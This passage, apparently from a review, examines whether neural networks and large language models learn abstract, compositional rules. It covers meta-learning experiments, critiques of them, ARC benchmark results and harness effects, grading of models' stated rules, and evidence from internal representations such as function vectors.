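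Lake and Baroni trained a network with about 1.4 million weights on 100,000 episodes, each with a randomly generated grammar. The network had to answer the queries in each episode and also reproduce the answers to the study examples. The grammars all came from the same family of possible rules. Each had four colour words and three function words, and every function arranged one or two neighbouring items into a longer sequence.

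### People and the network on the same test

Lake and Baroni gave 25 people 14 study examples and 10 queries. They answered 80.7% of the queries correctly, and the network, a transformer, answered 82.4%. On queries whose answers were longer than any in the study examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%. When the same transformer was trained in the ordinary way on the 14 study examples alone, it got none of the queries right in any of ten runs, even though Lake and Baroni used the test data to choose when to stop training.

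The two averages are close partly by design. Lake and Baroni wanted to model people's mistakes as well as their successes, so they paired about a fifth of the training queries with answers that imitated common human errors. They chose this proportion to match human accuracy. The network's 82.4% is an average over answers sampled from its output probabilities. When the most systematic of ten trained networks always gave its most likely answer, it got every query right. This result is better evidence of systematicity than the match with people.

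The network's errors also differed somewhat from people's. The network treated every word as if it named a colour in 56.3% of its errors, compared with 24.4% of people's errors.

*Compositional learning of functions in humans and machines* (Zhou, Lake and Williams, 2024) applied the same method to cartoon cars that pass through factory units. Each unit changes one part of the car, and the order can matter, since a unit that paints windows does nothing to a car that has no window yet. People scored 85.7% and the network 81.9% on test functions that the network had not seen in training.

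The network had scored 97.9% on its own validation episodes, which also used unseen functions, so those alone don't explain the lower score. The cause may be the particular examples used in the human experiment. Further training on human answers and on artificial episodes with human-like mistakes raised its score to 88.6%.

### Ordinary training and MLC on the same data

Lake and Baroni also tested MLC on two established benchmarks, SCAN and COGS. In SCAN, a model turns instructions such as "walk twice" into actions such as WALK WALK. In one of its tests, "jump" appears only on its own in the training data, and the model must then carry out instructions like "jump around right twice and walk thrice". In COGS, a model translates English sentences into logical formulas, and many of the tests use a noun or verb that appeared only once in training.

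Lake and Baroni created episodes by shuffling word meanings within the benchmarks' own training data. "Jump" might mean WALK in one episode and LOOK in the next, and the network had to infer each word's meaning from the study examples. At test time, all words had their normal meanings. The table gives error rates.

| Test | Ordinary training | MLC |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, same distribution as training | 0.00% | 0.02% |
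| SCAN, new uses of "jump" | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, new uses of "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| SCAN, new uses of "opposite right" | 100.00% | 0.06% |
| COGS, same distribution as training | 0.12% | 0.34% |
| COGS, new uses of nouns and verbs | 6.08% | 0.87% |

The two methods used the same type of network and the same original examples, and did almost equally well on familiar data. The difference on new combinations is therefore a gain in effective robustness, far larger than any in the image experiments.

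However, Lake and Baroni knew which kind of novelty the tests contained. On SCAN they shuffled words like "jump" and "left" but not "twice" and "around". On COGS they shuffled 406 common nouns, 103 proper nouns and two classes of verbs. This resembles the balancing method in Tan and colleagues' experiments, which worked well but required knowing in advance which variable would cause trouble.

MLC had an error rate of 100% on other kinds of novelty: SCAN instructions that required longer outputs than those in training, and three types of new sentence structure in COGS. Lake and Baroni conclude that meta-learning helps when a new episode resembles the practice episodes, even if its queries differ from its study examples, but not when the episode lies outside the range of practice. They suggest that practising on longer outputs and new structures might extend that range, since the network handled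 longer outputs in the invented-word task.

*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) reports a similar contrast between learning in the weights and learning in context. The task places 25 coloured animals on a five-by-five grid where, for example, the colour determines the column and the animal determines the row. The learner sees the positions of nine animals and has to infer the other 16. A network that learned the task by ordinary weight updates learned the nine but did poorly on new combinations. Networks first trained on similar tasks could combine what they had learned about a colour and an animal without any further change to their weights.

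Existing large language models also generalized to new combinations on this task without being trained on such episodes. This fits the view that ordinary pretraining on large amounts of text already provides practice at learning from context. But that practice isn't always enough, as GPT-4 scored 58% on Lake and Baroni's invented-word task.

### From invented words to grid puzzles

*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) moved the method from words to coloured grids like those of ARC. In each episode, three cues determine what happens to an object. For example, L-shaped objects may move down one cell, green objects may flip, and objects that share a grid with a certain grey object may grow upward. The 12 study examples show each cue alone twice and each pair of cues twice. The query shows an object to which all three cues apply, such as a green L next to the grey object.

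The dataset has five kinds of transformation: moving, rotating, reflecting, extending and recolouring. There are ten ways to choose three of them. In the main experiment, the network trained on eight of these triples and was tested on the other two, which included moving, rotating and extending. The network had 5.7 million weights and trained on about 83,000 episodes.

The table gives the share of output grids that were correct in every cell. In the easier version, the study examples were three demonstrations of the full combination. In the harder version, they showed only single cues and pairs.

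| Model | Full combination shown | Only parts and pairs shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.3% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.1% | 2.7% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 64.0% | 0.5% |
| 8-billion-weight ARC model | 95.7% | 0.7% |
| The same, with test-time training | not tested | 78.2% |
| Small network trained with MLC | 99.9% | 78.3% |

The 8-billion-weight model came from the winning entry to the 2024 ARC Prize, and its developers had trained it on many ARC-style puzzles. Like o3-mini, it usually did well when it saw the full combination and almost always failed when it had to build the combination from parts, so the grid format was not its main problem.

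The comparison favours the small network because only that network had trained on this family of tasks. Each of its training episodes contained three cues and ended with a query that combined them. The general models were first given this format in the prompt. In about 31% of its errors, o3-mini applied only one transformation when the query required three.

Test-time training on the study examples gave the 8-billion-weight model practice on the same family of tasks and raised its accuracy to that of the small network. In 72% of its remaining errors, the model still applied only two of the three transformations, the most that its study examples had combined. Practice on these tasks evidently mattered more than size, and a large model could get that practice without a separate meta-learning stage.

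These results are some evidence that scale alone was not enough for models of early 2025, but they are weak evidence about current models. The final version of the paper, from February 2026, includes no general model newer than those in the table, and nobody seems to have published scores for later models on this test. Mondorf and colleagues tested newer models on related puzzles in the later *ConceptARC at Scale*, but those puzzles were not built around unseen combinations.

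### What the small network needed

In *Compositional-ARC*, Mondorf and colleagues repeated the experiment three times, holding out a different pair of triples each time. The small network averaged 86.7% across all four splits, compared with 78.3% in the main experiment. They then removed parts of the training procedure one by one.

| Training procedure | Average accuracy over four splits |
|---|---|
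| Complete | 86.7% |
| Without reproducing the study answers | 69.1% |
| Without examples of single cues | 75.3% |
| Without examples of pairs | 21.0% |

The last row suggests that the network mostly learned to extend pairs to triples. It was much worse at building a triple directly from single transformations. Some of this gap may be unavoidable, because the order of two transformations can matter. Extending an object to the left and then rotating it gives a different result from rotating it first, and examples of single cues can't show which order is right.

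More varied training seemed to help. Mondorf and colleagues made a second dataset in which objects could move one or two cells in any direction, grow in any direction and take on four colours instead of two. Accuracy on new combinations was 88.1% for this dataset and 78.3% for the simpler one. The test grids also differed and each figure comes from one run, but the result fits the regression experiments, in which task diversity helped a network learn a general procedure.

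They also trained a network in the ordinary way on one fixed set of rules. It fitted its training data almost perfectly and scored 0% on new combinations. We would expect this if changing the rules in every episode is essential, but this network also had only 1,260 training examples, far fewer than the one trained with MLC, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of meta-learning.

### Failures inside the training range

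Goodale and Mascarenhas tested Lake and Baroni's most accurate network, which was trained without the imitated human errors, on more queries. They kept the original grammar and study examples, generated 100 random query strings with Lake and Baroni's code, and tried each string with every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 of the strings correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

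They looked closely at one string, which corresponds to "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep" in the episode above. The correct answer is YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW RED YELLOW RED. The network gave the right pattern for 46% of the assignments. Lake suggested shuffling the study examples in case their order was the problem, and shuffling them raised the figure to 64%. Accuracy also depended on which colour had appeared only on its own, although a systematic learner should treat all colours alike. With the original order, accuracy was 62% for green and 16% for yellow.

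Goodale and Mascarenhas contrast this string with a very similar one that the network had answered correctly, "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep". This contrast shows less than it seems to, because the answer to the second string is six yellow circles, and a network could put the parts in the wrong order and still be right. The result for the 100 random strings doesn't depend on this comparison and is more damaging.

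Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, found similar inconsistencies in Lake and Baroni's own test episodes. On the three worst episodes, the network answered 41%, 52% and 54% of the queries correctly. In the worst one, it confused a word meaning "twice" with one meaning "thrice", apparently because the only study example of the first word also contained the second. The researchers seem to have used the version trained to imitate human errors, which should get about a fifth of its answers wrong, but that would not account for scores this low.

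They also checked how new the test grammars were, and found that 179 of the 200 validation episodes had a combination of function rules that also occurred in training, ignoring which word stood for which rule. So in most episodes the network had to recognize familiar rules under new names, which is useful but falls short of learning a new rule.

### Repeating once, four times or nine times

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested new rules by changing how many times "fep" repeats a colour. In training, every function's output had contained two to eight colours. The network could learn to repeat a colour two to eight times, with accuracy falling as the number rose, but not once or nine times. For either of these rules, it failed even to copy answers that appeared in the study examples.

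The failure to repeat a colour nine times is the least surprising. Lake and Baroni had already said that the network would not go beyond its training distribution, and no training answer was longer than eight colours. Repeating once doesn't require a long answer, because the answer is the same single colour as for "dax" by itself.

Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained new networks with different mixtures of rules. When they left out repetition by four but kept the numbers on either side of four, the network could not reliably learn to repeat four times. "Repeat n times" is a very simple abstract concept, and a learner that had it would fill this gap easily. The network seems to have learned a separate rule for each number in its training.

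They also point out that MLC cannot recover from such gaps because its weights are frozen, whereas MAML can keep learning and can even learn symbols that were absent from its earlier training.

Lake and Baroni do not appear to have published a direct reply to either critique. Their original article reports that the most systematic network could infer some rules absent from its training. This is hard to reconcile with the failure at four unless success depends heavily on the rule. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), which Lake co-wrote, comes closest to a response. It attributes recent progress to both scale and practice, and accepts that networks still generalize less well than people to new combinations, but says the gap is smaller than ever. It also argues that people rely on heuristics that depart from strict rules.

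People might therefore fail on some of these queries too. Goodale and Mascarenhas doubt it but did not test anyone. The critiques also do not affect the results on SCAN and COGS. They undermine the claim that the network has learned to combine rules in general, but MLC still made a standard network far more robust to the specific kinds of novelty it was trained on.

### Separating a rule from its statistics

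A network can also succeed on new tasks without learning the rule that generated them, if some statistical pattern always accompanies the rule. *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) presents an experiment designed to distinguish learning the rule from learning only the pattern. Players see a seven-by-seven board of covered tiles and try to uncover all the red ones while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. Each set of boards follows one of eight rules. For instance, the red tiles may form a rectangle, a symmetrical pattern, or a shape and its copy.

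For each rule, the researchers made control boards with nearly the same statistics as the boards that followed the rule. They trained a network on the rule-following boards to predict a hidden tile from the other 48. Then they took a random board and redrew its tiles one at a time according to the network's predictions, going over the whole board 20 times. The resulting boards, which they call "task metamers", look locally like the originals, but no rule generated them.

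The two boards below are invented to show the idea. Red tiles are marked with #.

```
RECTANGLE            CONTROL
. . . . . . .        . . . . . . .
. . . . . . .        . . . . . . .
. # # # # # .        . . # # # . .
. # # # # # .        . # # # # . .
. . . . . . .        . # # # . . .
. . . . . . .        . . . . . . .
. . . . . . .        . . . . . . .
```

Both boards have 10 red tiles and 14 edges where a red tile meets a blue one. A player who knows only that red tiles tend to touch other red tiles should do about equally well on both. A player who knows that the shape is a rectangle has an advantage on the left board, because two opposite corners determine all the other tiles. This knowledge doesn't help on the right board and may mislead the player. Better performance on the rule boards than on the controls therefore suggests that a player uses the rule.

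Kumar and colleagues compared the real boards with their controls on the number of red tiles and on how often neighbouring tiles and chains of three matched. The differences were significant only for the pyramid and symmetry rules, so the controls closely resembled the real boards on these measures for the other six rules.

They then used meta-reinforcement learning to train separate recurrent networks for each rule and each set of controls, and tested the networks on new boards of the same kind. People played the same test boards without training. People did better on the rule boards than on the controls, whereas the networks on average did slightly better on the controls. People beat the networks on seven of the eight rules.

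However, people did no better with symmetry than with its controls, perhaps because symmetry is hard to spot when most tiles are covered, and the networks did better on real rectangles and crosses than on the controls. Averaged over all the controls, the networks' lead over people was too small to be statistically significant. Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other types of network, including a transformer, and on average all three also did better on the controls.

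The difference also appeared in individual moves. On one partly uncovered symmetrical board, the network preferred a tile that symmetry guaranteed to be blue, while most people chose one guaranteed to be red. Some networks trained on boards that followed a rule did better on control boards, which they had never seen, than on new boards that followed the same rule. The same was true of a network trained on all eight rules together, so training on more rules did not make it rely on them.

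The controls may have given the networks an advantage, since another neural network generated them and may have produced patterns that are easy for such networks to learn. People also had a lifetime of experience with rectangles and symmetry. The experiment therefore can't show that networks are unable to learn these rules, and the results for rectangles and crosses suggest that they sometimes do. But it shows that good performance on new tasks from the training distribution is poor evidence that a meta-learner has learned the rule behind them.

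A likely explanation is that every rule board in training also had the statistics that go with the rule, so relying on those statistics always worked. Training across tasks weakens a shortcut only if the shortcut fails in some of them. Lake and Baroni's network learned not to memorize word meanings, which changed constantly across its training episodes, but it did not generalize beyond the permitted lengths, which stayed fixed.

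## Tests of abstract reasoning in general-purpose models

Kumar and colleagues' networks could do well on new boards without using the rule behind them. General-purpose models might also do well on puzzle tests without using the underlying rules, and their scores on these tests have become very high within two years.

### ARC scores from 2024 to 2026

In the 2024 ARC competition, the best program solved about 54% of the hidden grid puzzles. Soon afterwards, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 solved 76% of a similar set at low effort and 88% at high effort. The organisers then released ARC-AGI-2, which has harder puzzles in the same format. In the paper that introduced it, Chollet and colleagues (2025) reported that o3 scored 3%.

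ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with small games. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model receives a 64×64 grid of colour codes and a set of legal actions at each step, but no description of the rules, the goal or which cells form an object. The score compares the number of actions the model needs on each level with the number that people need on their first try. A score of 100% means finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline, so a model also loses points if it solves a level in more actions than the baseline.

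The scores for November 2026 come from two posts by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes the results the ARC Prize foundation measured for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* covers Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

| Test | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
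| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | March 2026 | Best model at launch | 0.51% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |
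| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

Much smaller systems have improved too. Entries to the ARC competition must run offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026, and that the best competition entry on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%.

### How much the test setup matters

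A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 can depend heavily on its settings. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced GPT-5.6's poor results largely to forgetting. One setting let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and the other turned on compaction, which condenses a long history so the model can keep using it. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first.

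*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra in two setups. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
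| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning effort helped a great deal in the standard setup but made no difference in the adapted one. Much of the extra reasoning apparently only made up for what the model had lost between moves.

The title of Constantin's (2026) news report, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, is only partly right. A harness is the software around a model that feeds it observations and carries out its actions. The harness explains the difference between 62.7% and 99.9%. But in the standard setup, the best score rose from 0.51% to 79% in eight months, and most of that rise must come from better models.

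Zeng and colleagues report the most extreme effect of a harness. Their system, Schema, makes a model write down a game's mechanism as a program, check the program's predictions against earlier moves, and use it to plan. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% without Schema and 95.35% with it, using the same weights. Schema's developers could study these games in advance, and the system replayed any game on which it had scored below 80 and kept the better result. Both advantages inflate the score a little, but they can't account for a gain of 82 points. GPT-5.6 Sol could evidently work out the rules of most of these games once it had a method for testing and recording its guesses.

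In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes a competition entry built around Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open Chinese model. Its agents try short sequences of actions and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. This resembles memory-based meta-learning, with text files in place of the external memory in Santoro and colleagues' network. The system trains no weights on the test games, and it scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 and 87.22% on the one for ARC-AGI-2. Frieder credits a combination of many design choices, including some earlier reinforcement learning, so the scores don't show how much the note-taking contributed.

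Notes like these are also better evidence of abstract concepts than a score is. According to ARC Prize, Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, writing their mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, which would be hard to do by trial and error. Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of the field, called this impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, but added that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is, and that this is the key question.

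ARC scores don't show whether models can transfer abstract concepts to a new kind of task, because they measure performance on new problems in a known format. Each puzzle or game has its own rule, but developers have had years to train models on coloured grids. A model that has practised thousands of such puzzles and then solves new ones has generalized within a task distribution, which is what meta-learners do well. The change from puzzles to games was a shift between task distributions, and models at first scored close to zero on the games. Their scores recovered within months, but part of that recovery may come from practice on games of the same type.

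### The rules behind the answers

Psychologists distinguish performance, a person's score on a test, from competence, the ability the test is supposed to measure. Beger and colleagues applied this distinction to the 480 ConceptARC puzzles, 30 for each of 16 concepts. They tested three reasoning models from 2025 on the puzzles both as text, with digits for colours, and as images. In some runs the models could write and run Python code. Each model had one attempt per puzzle.

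| Correct grids | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| People | not tested | not tested | 73.0% | not tested |

Judged by accuracy alone, o3 seemed to understand these concepts better than people did when it was given text, and hardly at all when it was given images. To check this, Beger and colleagues sorted the solvers' stated rules by hand. An intended rule captures the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind, an unintended rule fits all the examples without capturing that concept, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit the examples. Four annotators independently sorted the same sample, and pairs of them agreed on 84.8% of the rules on average.

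The table shows results for the runs with Python. Percentages are shares of each solver's correct grids and of its wrong grids. Rows may not add up to 100% because some rules were missing or too unclear to classify.

| | Correct grid: intended | unintended | incorrect | Wrong grid: intended | unintended | incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 9.4% | 52.1% | 35.9% |
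| Claude, text | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 29.6% | 20.8% | 36.1% |
| Gemini, text | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 5.8% | 25.3% | 65.3% |
| o3, images | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% | 27.6% | 18.2% | 45.9% |
| Claude, images | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% | 11.2% | 2.7% | 71.4% |
| Gemini, images | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% | 20.1% | 5.8% | 71.2% |
| People, images | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | not collected | not collected | not collected |

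About 27% of o3's correct text answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's correct answers, so accuracy in text overstated how often o3 had found the concept. In images, accuracy understated it. More than a quarter of o3's wrong grids came with the intended rule, which means the model had found the concept but failed to produce the correct grid.

Combining these shares with the accuracies gives the proportion of all 480 puzzles on which o3 stated the intended rule, whatever it drew:

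| o3 | Correct grid | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 77% | 55% |
| Text, with Python | 76% | 57% |
| Images | 6% | 30% |
| Images, with Python | 29% | 40% |

Without Python, accuracy differs by 71 points between text and images, but the rate of intended rules differs by only 24. The rest of the accuracy gap has more to do with seeing and drawing than with abstraction. The models often misjudged the size of a grid, put objects slightly out of place or mixed up colours. Beger and colleagues found such visual errors in about half of o3's image answers even with Python.

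Accuracy also exaggerated the differences between models. With Python, o3 solved 76% of the text puzzles and Claude 55%, yet each produced the intended rule for 57% of them. About half of o3's lead came from applying the intended rule more reliably, and the rest came from correct grids it reached in other ways.

### Do unintended rules matter?

Some shortcuts relied on the numbers that represent colours. In a puzzle about "above" and "below", o3 looked for the cells with the largest colour number, because the out-of-place colour happened to have the higher number in both examples. Other shortcuts used a feature that tends to accompany the concept. When several shapes overlapped, Claude identified the bottom one as the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. That rule worked in all the examples, but it does not measure depth.

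Another rule that Beger and colleagues class as a shortcut looks more defensible. For a puzzle about "inside" and "outside", Gemini proposed erasing every magenta cell that touches an empty area connected to the edge of the grid. It is reasonable to define "inside" as not reachable from the edge, and a rule built on that definition might work in many other puzzles. The grading doesn't test whether it would, because it measures only how closely a rule matches the human concept.

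The table offers a partial check, since a rule that fits the examples must also work on one further grid. With text input and Python, o3 drew the correct grid for 96% of the puzzles where it stated the intended rule, but only 55% of those where it stated an unintended one. The figures were 95% and 54% for Gemini, and 77% and 36% for Claude. Harder puzzles may cause both unintended rules and wrong grids, so the rules may not explain the whole difference. Still, unintended rules were much less reliable even on a test grid made to resemble the examples.

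The stated rules seem to be a fair guide to what the models did, because the rule matched the grid in more than 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues examined. But a model's rule for the same puzzle often changes between runs. When they ran 48 puzzles three times, each model's rules fell into the same category all three times for only about 55% of the puzzles. One answer isn't enough to conclude that a model has or lacks a concept, because the model may produce the intended rule on one attempt and a shortcut on the next.

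The comparison with people is incomplete. Beger and colleagues took the human data from an earlier study, which collected no rules for wrong answers, and about 19% of the rules for correct answers were unclear or missing. People also saw only images, and they might have noticed patterns in the numbers too if they had been shown digits.

People also misread examples. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 75 ARC puzzles to 260 people, with up to three attempts at each. Participants solved about 90% in a supervised experiment and 80% in an online one. Many of the people who got a puzzle wrong drew the same wrong grid, probably because they had inferred the same mistaken rule. Over the session, participants began drawing sooner but became slightly less accurate, so practice made them more familiar with the format but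 no better at finding rules. People may state the intended rules more often than models do partly because the puzzles' designers chose concepts that come easily to people.

All three models are now old, and Beger and colleagues did not grade the rules of any newer ones, so their percentages are weak evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Their finding that accuracy can overstate or understate a model's abstract reasoning ability still applies.

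### Changing the surface but keeping the rule

A more direct test for shortcuts keeps the rule the same and changes something that should not matter. Beger and colleagues tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on ARC puzzles in which they had replaced each of the ten digits with a different symbol, such as an exclamation mark for 0. On ARC-AGI-1, accuracy fell from an average of 79% over two runs to 65%. On ARC-AGI-2, it fell from 23% to 15%.

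They conclude that training on ARC puzzles has made such models overfit to the digits. This is plausible, but models may also read long rows of punctuation less accurately than digits in any task. A control task with the same symbols but no rule to discover, such as copying a grid, would help distinguish the two explanations. Either way, GPT-5.2 kept more than four-fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 accuracy, so most of its success there did not depend on the digits.

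Researchers have made similar changes to letter-string analogies. In a typical problem, abc changes to abd, and the solver has to say what ijk changes to. The expected answer is ijl, since the rule replaces the last letter with its successor. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023) found that GPT-3 matched people on such problems. But the alphabet is common in training text, so the model might have relied on familiar sequences. An altered alphabet removes that help. If the letters run k, d, r, a, m, then kdr changes to kda, and by the same rule dra changes to drm.

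Lewis and Mitchell (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models*, and Hodel and West (2023) tested variations of these problems. Beger and colleagues summarize this work as showing that GPT-3 and GPT-4 were not robust to variations that left people's performance unaffected. We would expect this from a model that has learned the rule together with its usual letters. But an altered alphabet also adds a step, because the solver has to look up each letter's successor in an unfamiliar list, and a model could know the rule and still make a mistake in that step. People managed the extra step, so it isn't difficult for them, but it may have been for these models, which are now several years old.

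Tests with invented languages change the surface form further. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, described fictional languages to five models and asked them to write text in those languages, without giving any sample output. The languages combined features that are rare or absent in real ones, so following the usual word patterns would often give the wrong answer. The title refers to the view that language models only recombine surface patterns from their training text.

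There were three kinds of task. The first tested whether a model used a feature because it was told to or only because the prompt mentioned it. In the second, the model had to ignore a familiar similarity in meaning. In the third, it had to translate into a form that looked very different but kept the relations between the parts. Each model answered 50 times per rule, with small changes in the wording of the prompt.

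Zimmerman and colleagues found that every rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and most rules by most models. Some translations matched the answer key exactly. The models included GPT-4o and a version of Llama trained only to predict text, so this ability doesn't depend on the newest systems or on training to follow instructions. However, familiar wording still strongly influenced the models' output, and some models did much better than others.

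The experiment has an advantage over ARC because it includes no worked examples that a spurious rule could fit. But it gave models the rule in words and tested only whether they could apply it, whereas an ARC solver has to find the rule first. Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that models can sometimes use an abstract rule that conflicts with patterns in their training text. That is enough to refute the view that they never do, but robustness requires a model in use to follow the rule nearly every time.

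### Retraining only the input layer

In *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?*, Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2025) asked whether a model that fails abstract reasoning tests lacks the ability to reason or just can't read the problem. They started from work by Gendron and colleagues (2024), who had concluded from low scores that language models are not strong abstract reasoners. Yun and colleagues got similarly poor results with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. It scored 26.4% on a task that involves working out from a few observations which objects switch on a light, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. On a task that involves continuing a pattern of shapes described in words, it scored 12.9%, where guessing gives 12.5%.

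Yun and colleagues then froze the whole network except its embedding layer, which encodes the words of the input for the other layers. Training this layer alone on examples of a task worked about as well as fine-tuning throughout the network, and sometimes solved the task perfectly. The exception was ARC, where accuracy stayed low. They attributed this to the complexity and length of the puzzles.

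They found the same with pictures when they attached a small, untrained vision network to the frozen language model and trained only the new part. The combined model scored 95.5% on the light task when it received each object as a separate cropped image. The frozen model had scored 26.4% when it read accurate captions of the same scenes. The layers that do most of the processing had not changed, so they must already have been able to support the task given suitable input.

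Whether this ability is abstract depends on whether it transfers. Yun and colleagues trained a model's embedding layer on shape patterns with a single figure in the centre, then moved to two more complicated layouts. After 80 examples of a new layout, the model did about as well as one trained directly on all 8,000. As a control, they repeated the first stage with randomly shuffled answers, which kept the vocabulary and format but destroyed the logic. The model still learned the new layouts almost as quickly, so most of what transferred was familiarity with the words, and little of it was reasoning.

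Without this control, the experiment would have supported the opposite conclusion. It covers only one family of tasks and one model from 2023, but it shows how easily an efficient start on a new task can be mistaken for a shared concept.

### Unfamiliar format or missing concept?

Yun and colleagues compare language models to older symbolic programs. A database that answers queries written in one language fails on queries in another, yet people still consider its logic abstract. They argue that needing input in a particular format is a consequence of abstraction, not evidence against it. They also borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a thermostat, whose control mechanism is abstract enough to regulate the water level in a tank, but only after someone connects it to a different sensor.

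The thermostat analogy has a weakness, which they partly concede. Connecting a new sensor to a thermostat adds nothing to its control mechanism, but training an embedding layer or a vision network on thousands of examples may teach it part of the task itself. Better input also didn't always help. In a word-learning test, the model had to choose among five descriptions of a scene, so guessing would give 20%. On the subtask about relations, it scored 17% with cropped images and between 16% and 18% with perfect symbolic descriptions, so the image format was not the obstacle on this subtask. The other systems did no better than about 22%, so the subtask may be difficult for some unrelated reason.

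The evidence supports both explanations, but for different failures. Format and memory explain most of the low scores on images and on the early ARC-AGI-3 games, where the same model did far better with a different input or harness, or stated the right rule but drew the wrong grid. Shortcuts better explain the unintended rules in text, because the models could read the input but chose a rule that failed on the next grid. The failures on altered alphabets and swapped symbols fit either explanation, because changing the symbols disrupts both shortcuts and input formats that the model has learned to read.

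An unfamiliar format only partly excuses a failure of robustness. A new scanner also changes the format, and a pneumonia model that misreads its images still gives wrong diagnoses. But a format problem may need only a better encoding, a tool or a way to keep notes, sometimes without any change to the model's weights. These remedies don't help a model that has learned the wrong rule, which still needs examples in which the shortcut fails.

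## Evidence from models' internal representations

A language model that gives correct antonyms in English, in French and in multiple-choice questions may use one concept of "opposite" for all three, or it may have learned three separate procedures. Its answers in these formats would look the same either way, though testing a fourth format might reveal a difference. Asking the model for its rule, as Beger and colleagues did with grid puzzles, narrows the possibilities, but a model can output a rule it did not use.

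Researchers with access to a model's activations can also test whether those activations are similar wherever the concept occurs, and whether changing them changes the model's answers.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, turn the first test into a definition. Let f(x) be the model's representation of an input x that involves some concept, and let t be any change that keeps the concept but alters the surface, such as translating the prompt. The representation is invariant if

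f(t(x)) = f(x)

for every such t. It must also differ between concepts, since a representation that never changed would pass trivially. Real networks meet the condition only approximately, so invariance is a matter of degree.

### Extracting a function vector

As a transformer reads a text, each layer adds to a list of numbers at every position, the hidden state. Part of what it adds comes from attention heads, small units that bring in information from earlier positions. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that carry the task a model has inferred from the examples in its prompt. Their method has four steps:

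1. Give the model many prompts with correct examples of a task, such as hot → cold and big → small, and record each head's average output at the last position.
2. Shuffle the answers so that the examples no longer follow a rule. Run the model again, overwrite one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
3. Repeat this for every head and many tasks, and keep the heads with the largest average effect.
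4. Add up those heads' average outputs for one task. The sum is the task's function vector.

The researchers trigger the task by adding the vector to the hidden state about a third of the way through the network while the model processes a new prompt. In GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, they use 10 of the 448 heads. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and plurals. It counts only words that the model got right when it saw ten correct examples.

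| Prompt | GPT-J | Llama 2, 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 5.5% | 8.2% |
| No examples, with function vector | 57.5% | 83.8% |
| Shuffled examples | 39.1% | 52.3% |
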